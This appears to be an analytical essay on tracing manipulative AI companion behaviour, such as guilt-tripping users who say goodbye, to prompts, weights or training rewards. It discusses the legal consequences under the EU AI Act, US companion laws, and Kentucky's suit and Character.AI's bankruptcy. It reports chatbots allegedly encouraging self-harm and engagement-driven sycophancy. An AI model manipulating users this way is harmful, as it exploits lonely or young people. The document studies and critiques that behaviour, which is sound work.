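| Prompts and surrounding software | How much the company's instructions, filters and selection step add | Why the model responds to them as it does |
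| Weights | How the model behaves without the rest of the app, and how it differs from the model it was built on | Which part of the training made the difference |
| Checkpoints and training data | Which stage raised the rate and, after retraining, which data or reward was responsible | Whether anyone expected the behaviour or noticed it |
| Reward logs, A/B tests and internal messages | What the company rewarded and measured, who knew about the behaviour, and when | Anything the company never measured or wrote down |

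Tests of the public app go out of date quickly because companies keep changing it. In *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, Oberoi (2026) describes failing to reproduce replies that Kentucky's attorney general says Character.AI's chatbots gave in 2025. By the time of the test, the company had restricted open-ended chats for minors and added crisis tools. Even many harmless replies would not show how the previous year's model behaved.

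### One complaint, followed through the levels

Suppose a woman complains to her state's attorney general about her AI companion Eli, a brooding musician character created by another user. Whenever she says good night, Eli answers with something like "Fine. Everyone leaves eventually." The company offers four defences: she encouraged it, Eli's creator wrote him that way, the model came from a supplier, and nobody could have known. The figures below are invented, and each rate comes from 300 different conversations that end in a goodbye.

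The auditor opens new accounts and says good night to Eli, who guilt-trips 40% of these test users. None of them encouraged it, so the replies can be explained without the woman's behaviour. The auditor then creates a bland character on the same app, and it guilt-trips 31% of users. The 9-point difference has a margin of error of about 8 points. Eli's author may have made the guilt-tripping somewhat more common, but most of it occurs without anything the author wrote.

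Once the company hands over its hidden prompt, the auditor finds an instruction to "keep the scene emotionally alive" and deletes it. The bland character's rate falls from 31% to 27%, a change within the margin of error. The instruction probably accounts for at most 11 percentage points, even though it looks incriminating.

With the weights, the auditor can run the model outside the app. The model still guilt-trips users in 26% of conversations, so the filters and other software make little difference. The supplier's original model does so in only 3% of the same conversations. The rate rose after the company began its own training, so the company can't put most of the blame on its supplier.

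The rate is 5% after fine-tuning on romantic dialogues and 26% after preference training, which included a reward for longer conversations. The auditor returns to the fine-tuned checkpoint and repeats preference training several times without that reward, and the rate stays at about 6%. The dialogues alone were therefore not enough to produce the higher rate, although they may have made it easier for the reward to push the model towards using guilt. When the auditor puts a retrained model back into the app, with Eli and the original prompt, the rate is 10% instead of 40%.

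The evidence of what people at the company knew comes from an A/B test report, not from attribution. The report records that conversations were 8% longer and includes a tester's note that the companion "gets weird at bedtime". A manager replied that the team could look at it after launch, so the company can no longer claim that nobody noticed.

In practice the levels may come in a different order. A regulator with a subpoena may obtain internal messages long before it can run a model. The tester's note would have helped greatly in choosing which experiment to run first.

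### Purpose, effect and defective design

Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation.

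The word "purposefully" suggests that a regulator must prove a purpose, but the word "effect" suggests that it need not. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 support the second, broader reading. They state that a system may have learned manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback without anyone intending it. On that reading, a company could not escape the ban merely by showing that its companion had learned pleading from novels in its training data.

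Significant harm will probably be harder to prove. A hook that keeps someone chatting for another eighty seconds would probably not qualify, but months of pressure that separated a lonely user from their friends might. Tracing the behaviour through training can't show whether the harm was significant, because that evidence has to come from what happened to users.

The two best-known American statutes on companions apply regardless of where a behaviour came from, and neither mentions guilt-tripping. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to disclose that a companion is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled. Operators must also have a protocol for conversations about suicide and, at least every three hours, remind users they know to be minors to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue. An earlier draft would have required operators to take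 reasonable steps to stop companions from encouraging more engagement, but legislators removed that clause.

New York's law, in force since November 2025, likewise requires a protocol for suicidal users and regular reminders that the companion is not human. It defines companions partly by their asking unprompted questions about emotions, but it does not prohibit those questions. A company could comply with both laws, as originally enacted, even if its companion begged every user not to leave.

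In many American states, a product-liability claimant who alleges a defective design must show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk, but doesn't have to prove intent. Retraining experiments suit this test well because they produce alternative designs. The version of Eli that guilt-trips 10% of users is strong evidence that the original was defective, if users like the two versions about equally. The clean record of the wellness app Flourish is weaker evidence, because Flourish is a different kind of product.

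The claimant must also persuade a court that the chatbot is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge let product-liability claims against Character.AI proceed where they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas or expression in it. The suit was brought by the mother of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died by suicide. The parties later settled, so no jury decided whether the app was defective. If other courts make the same distinction, the origin of a behaviour could decide a case. A reward that favours guilt trips looks like part of the design, while a line in a character description that makes the character jealous looks more like expression.

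The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to software placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and covers medically recognised psychological harm. Courts can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and can presume that the product was defective if the company fails to comply, which gives companies a good reason to keep their checkpoints.

Consumer-protection law is broader still. Kentucky's act prohibits unfair, false, misleading or deceptive practices. A company that advertises a companion as safe while knowing of serious risks may have deceived customers, regardless of what caused those risks. However, the state is seeking $2,000 for each *willful* violation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026). So even if the state can prove a violation without proving intent, the size of the penalty may depend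 on the company's state of mind.

### Kentucky's explanations of Character.AI's behaviour

Kentucky's suit was the first by a US state against an AI chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. The defendants are the company behind Character.AI and its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas Adiwarsana (not the De Freitas who led the farewell audit). No court has ruled on whether the suit's allegations are true.

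The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) gives more than one explanation for the chatbots' behaviour. It alleges that the defendants controlled the training and reinforcement learning and "intentionally programmed the system to simulate human personalities and emotional expression". It also blames training on "vast, uncurated internet data sets", which it alleges the defendants knew or should have known would create a risk of harmful content. A Texas family made a similar claim in 2024, alleging that a preference for sensational and violent replies was "inherent to the underlying data and design" (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Autistic Teen’s Family Says AI Bots Promoted Self-Harm, Murder*, 2024).

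Kentucky's two explanations can both be true. A company can intend its chatbots to seem emotional and also carelessly train them on unsuitable text. But an auditor would test the first explanation by examining the company's instructions, fine-tuning and rewards, and the second by examining the base model and its training text.

The people who write the characters complicate both explanations. The complaint acknowledges that users can give a character its name, description and example dialogue, and that the chatbot's replies depend on this definition and the chat history. It also alleges that the company created many of the characters, partly in response to demand and market trends. Who wrote a character matters because Section 230, a federal law, generally protects online services from liability for content that other people supply. The Kentucky Attorney General argues that the chatbots'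 words come from the defendants' own system and training.

Comparing the original character with a bland one, as in Eli's case, would test that argument well. If both produced similar harmful replies, the character's author could not be the main cause. If only the original did, the company could more plausibly blame the author, though Kentucky could answer that the company's model generated the replies and its software recommended the character.

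In October 2026, Kentucky filed a version of its complaint without the earlier redactions. Horwitz (2026), in *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*, describes transcripts from 2025 in which chatbots allegedly insulted users and encouraged them to harm themselves. It is unclear what led to these replies. A tester might have provoked the chatbots, or a character's description might have called for cruelty. An auditor could use the company's logs to identify which character and model produced the replies, and then replay the conversations.

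The newly public evidence includes an email from March 2025 in which a user told Character.AI's help centre about an aggressive chatbot. The email is evidence of what the company had been told, but it doesn't show whether the right people read it or what caused the chatbot's aggression. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) also mentions company records showing more than 21.6 million American accounts, which bear on the scale of any harm. None of this evidence shows what the company rewarded during training.

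To show what the founders knew, the complaint relies heavily on their earlier work at Google, which had declined to release similar chatbots. It quotes Shazeer as saying that large companies worry about "launching products that can say anything". But someone can know that a model might say anything without knowing that it pressures teenagers in a particular way. Test results or a series of similar user complaints would be much stronger evidence.

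### When the origin matters

The origin of a behaviour affects what a court should order. Knox and colleagues treat each possible cause of a harmful trait as a point where designers, companies or policymakers could intervene. An intervention aimed at the wrong cause may do nothing. If a sentence in the prompt makes a companion jealous, as may have happened with xAI's Ani, the company can delete that sentence in minutes. If a reward caused the jealousy, the company has to retrain the model or go back to an earlier checkpoint. An order to remove the worst dialogues from the training data could be expensive and still leave the behaviour in place if the model also learned it from many other sources.

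A court order that specifies an outcome avoids some of this difficulty. It could require that the companion guilt-trip users in fewer than 1% of goodbyes in tests by an outside auditor, and leave the engineers to work out how. Tracing the cause would then be mainly the company's problem. The auditor would have to change the tests regularly, though, or the company might fix only the companion's replies to the messages it expected the auditor to send.

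The origin of manipulative behaviour also matters when several parties share responsibility. A supplier whose model already pleads with users should answer for that pleading, while an app developer that adds an engagement reward should answer for any increase in it. The author of a possessive character is less responsible, especially if the platform paid for popular characters and promoted the possessive ones. If two parties' contributions multiply each other, experiments can show what would have happened if either had acted differently, but they can't determine how to split the damages fairly.

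The relationship between Google and Character.AI shows how the supplier question can arise. Google licensed the start-up's technology in 2024 and rehired its founders. Horwitz reports that Google denies any role in developing Character.AI's products. However, Google was also a party to the settlement with Setzer's mother. The founders' earlier employment at Google does not by itself make Google the supplier of the model. To treat it as one, a claimant would need records of what weights, code or data passed between the companies.

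In some claims, the alleged violation is the use of the training data itself. According to Mondaq, Kentucky alleges that Character.AI repurposed user data to fine-tune its model and concealed how it used children's data. To prove this, the state needs records showing that the chats entered the training set. It doesn't need to show that they changed the model's behaviour, which is the hardest part of attribution.

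### When the company knew and carried on

If a company measured the harm and kept the feature, the origin of the behaviour matters much less. In Eli's case, suppose the tester had written in the note that the companion was guilt-tripping lonely users and that several had stopped seeing friends, and the manager had launched it anyway. A lawyer would gain little by proving that the guilt-tripping came from a reward signal rather than from romantic fiction in the training data, since the company could have stopped it either way.

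Eight states filed coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026 that rely partly on this kind of reasoning. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the states mainly accuse the company of claiming that harmful products were safe. The states also allege that some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion are evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users, raise engagement and build dependency.

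That last step needs more evidence than the behaviour itself. Preference data can make a model sycophantic even when nobody chose the data for its flattery, as happened with OLMo 3. OpenAI's own account of the withdrawn GPT-4o update gives the states better evidence of knowledge than of purpose. It shows that testers had raised doubts before the release, but not that anybody wanted users to become dependent. To prove that, the states would need launch decisions or targets that counted dependency, or something close to it, as success.

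ChatGPT is a general assistant, and the suits cover much more than companionship, including medical advice and data collection. But a court's decision on whether sycophancy can be evidence of manipulation would matter to companion companies, whose products imitate emotion more openly.

### Is an unplanned behaviour less culpable?

Many people would judge a company that instructed its companion to make users feel guilty more harshly than one whose model learned to do so from old novels. There is a good argument for this view, since punishment is supposed to respond to choices and the second company did not choose this behaviour. Large models also have too many possible behaviours for anyone to test them all. If unforeseen behaviour always brought the same penalty as deliberate manipulation, companies would have less reason to be careful.

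Liability based on knowledge could also discourage testing. A company that measures guilt-tripping creates a document that a prosecutor can later use, whereas it could truthfully say it didn't know if it had never looked.

Courts usually consider what a company should have known as well as what it did know. By late 2025, the farewell audit was public, and any company could have repeated it on its own app in an afternoon. After that, a developer that hadn't checked could hardly call the behaviour unforeseeable. Even if the company never chose the guilt trips, it also made choices that led to them, such as rewarding longer conversations or marketing a character as a devoted partner.

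Liability and punishment can also be decided separately. A harmed user needs compensation whether or not anyone planned the harm, which is partly why strict product liability exists. Extra penalties can depend on what the company knew, as Kentucky's do. That a behaviour was unplanned is therefore a fair reason for a smaller fine when it is first discovered. It is a much weaker excuse after the company has received complaints, and no excuse for leaving a known problem in place because it helps retain users. Regulators could require regular tests and treat prompt correction as a reason for leniency, so that companies do not benefit from failing to look for problems.

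### What Character.AI's sale means for the evidence

An investigation can only use records that still exist. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Kentucky had filed the unredacted complaint five days earlier. US bankruptcy law generally lets a state continue an enforcement suit, but not collect a money judgment outside the bankruptcy. It doesn't ensure that anyone keeps a working copy of each old model.

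On 2 December, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) named the winning bidder as Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which offered over $32 million in cash and other consideration for assets including the app, the brand and the AI models. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, says the investment firm Octave Advisors backs the buyer. The sale still needed court approval at a December hearing, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

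State attorneys general have focused on privacy and safety. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) notes that Character.AI restricted minors' access voluntarily, so a buyer could reverse those measures. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that a draft contract for buyers left out all nine conditions the states had proposed.

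*Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) mentions what may be the most valuable records for tracing a behaviour. The states' filings say Character.AI told its proposed buyer that it had kept records showing, in material respects, where the transferred training data for each model came from and which consents applied. If those records are good, an auditor could find out whether a particular model had trained on users' chats, licensed fiction or another model's output. The auditor would still need the model and its checkpoints to find out how that text affected the model's behaviour.

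Protecting privacy may conflict with preserving this evidence. The states asked the court to exclude certain sensitive data, and models trained on that data, from the sale. They cited earlier cases in which the Federal Trade Commission ordered companies to destroy models built with improperly obtained data. Destroying a model stops a company from profiting from it, but also prevents anyone from testing it. The company says it will not transfer the accounts and data of users under 18. Those users' chats are the most sensitive it holds, and probably the most important to the cases about children.

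A court could protect both interests by having a neutral custodian keep a sealed copy. The buyer would receive neither the minors' chats nor any model the court had excluded. Approved experts could run tests on the custodian's computers without taking the data away, and the custodian would delete everything once the cases ended. The bankruptcy court already has a consumer privacy ombudsman, Lucy Thomson, who could advise on this.

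The copy would be most useful if it linked each reply to the exact versions of the model, prompt, character description, filter and reward model that produced it. Without these links, an expert may run a well-designed experiment on a model that the claimant never talked to. The company can record them at the time in only a few dozen bytes per message, but they may be impossible to reconstruct later. The custodian should also calculate a digital fingerprint of every file on receipt, so that both sides can later confirm that nobody has altered it.

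### The outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Two large AI developers have begun to let outsiders see more than their public products. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had received access similar to employees'. Anthropic compared them to bank examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

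The following month, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

An assessor with the same access as an employee might be able to see training data, reward logs and internal messages, which make up the bottom two rows of the access table. This depends on what that employee may open, since large companies restrict sensitive data even among their own staff. At OpenAI, an assessor can examine training data only if the agreed scope includes it. Redaction may also limit what assessors can publish, because companies often treat the composition of their training data as a trade secret.

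The assessors have relevant skills. Goodfire developed the probe that traced a harmful behaviour in OLMo 2 to preference pairs, and Apollo worked with OpenAI on the test of whether a model follows its grader. But a regulator can't send them a user's complaint and require an answer, and neither arrangement covers a companion company. Assessors of companion companies would need a right to inspect training data and reward records, written into law or a settlement so that the company couldn't withdraw it.

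### Would a court accept an attribution score?

In American federal courts, Rule 702 requires the side offering an expert to show that, more likely than not, the testimony is based on sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied. Under the Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision, judges consider whether anyone can test the method, whether other experts have reviewed it, its known error rate, any standards for using it, and how widely specialists accept it. Kentucky's courts use a similar approach.

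Influence functions do reasonably well on the first two points, because researchers can test them by retraining and have published a great deal about them. They do badly on the rest. Different methods often attribute the same behaviour to different examples, and there is no agreed procedure for choosing between methods. Published studies report how well the methods' results correlate with real retraining, but a judge needs to know how often a method would identify the wrong data.

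An expert's team could measure such a rate by making twenty copies of the training set, hiding guilt-tripping dialogues in one randomly chosen supplier's contribution to each, and training a model on each copy. For each model, a colleague who didn't know which supplier had been chosen would use the attribution method to name it. If the colleague were right 18 times, the success rate would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 68% to 99%. That result would be far more persuasive than a ranked list, though planted dialogues may be easier to trace than the scattered sources of manipulative behaviour that arises in ordinary training.

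Until somebody does this on a realistic companion model, influence scores and probe rankings shouldn't be admitted as proof that particular data caused a behaviour. They are good enough to justify a request for more documents or to choose which data to leave out of a retraining experiment. But an expert should be able to present results from randomly assigned prompts, A/B tests and repeated retraining, if the model and settings match what users received. These methods follow familiar principles, and an opponent can check their margins of error.

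The woman who complained about Eli would also have to connect the general result to her own conversations. American courts face a similar problem when a chemical raises the risk of a disease that some people would have developed anyway. Eli guilt-tripped 40% of users with the engagement reward and 10% without it. Among the guilt trips that occurred with the reward, the share that would not have happened without it is therefore at least

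(40 − 10) ÷ 40 = 75%

This is above the 50% that "more likely than not" requires, so her lawyer could use it to argue that the reward probably caused any given guilt trip, provided that her conversations resembled the test ones. The same calculation for Eli's description, using 40% with the original character and 31% with the bland one, gives about 23%. That would not be enough against Eli's author, even if the description did make the companion worse. Neither figure shows that the guilt trips harmed her, which she would have to prove with evidence about her own life.
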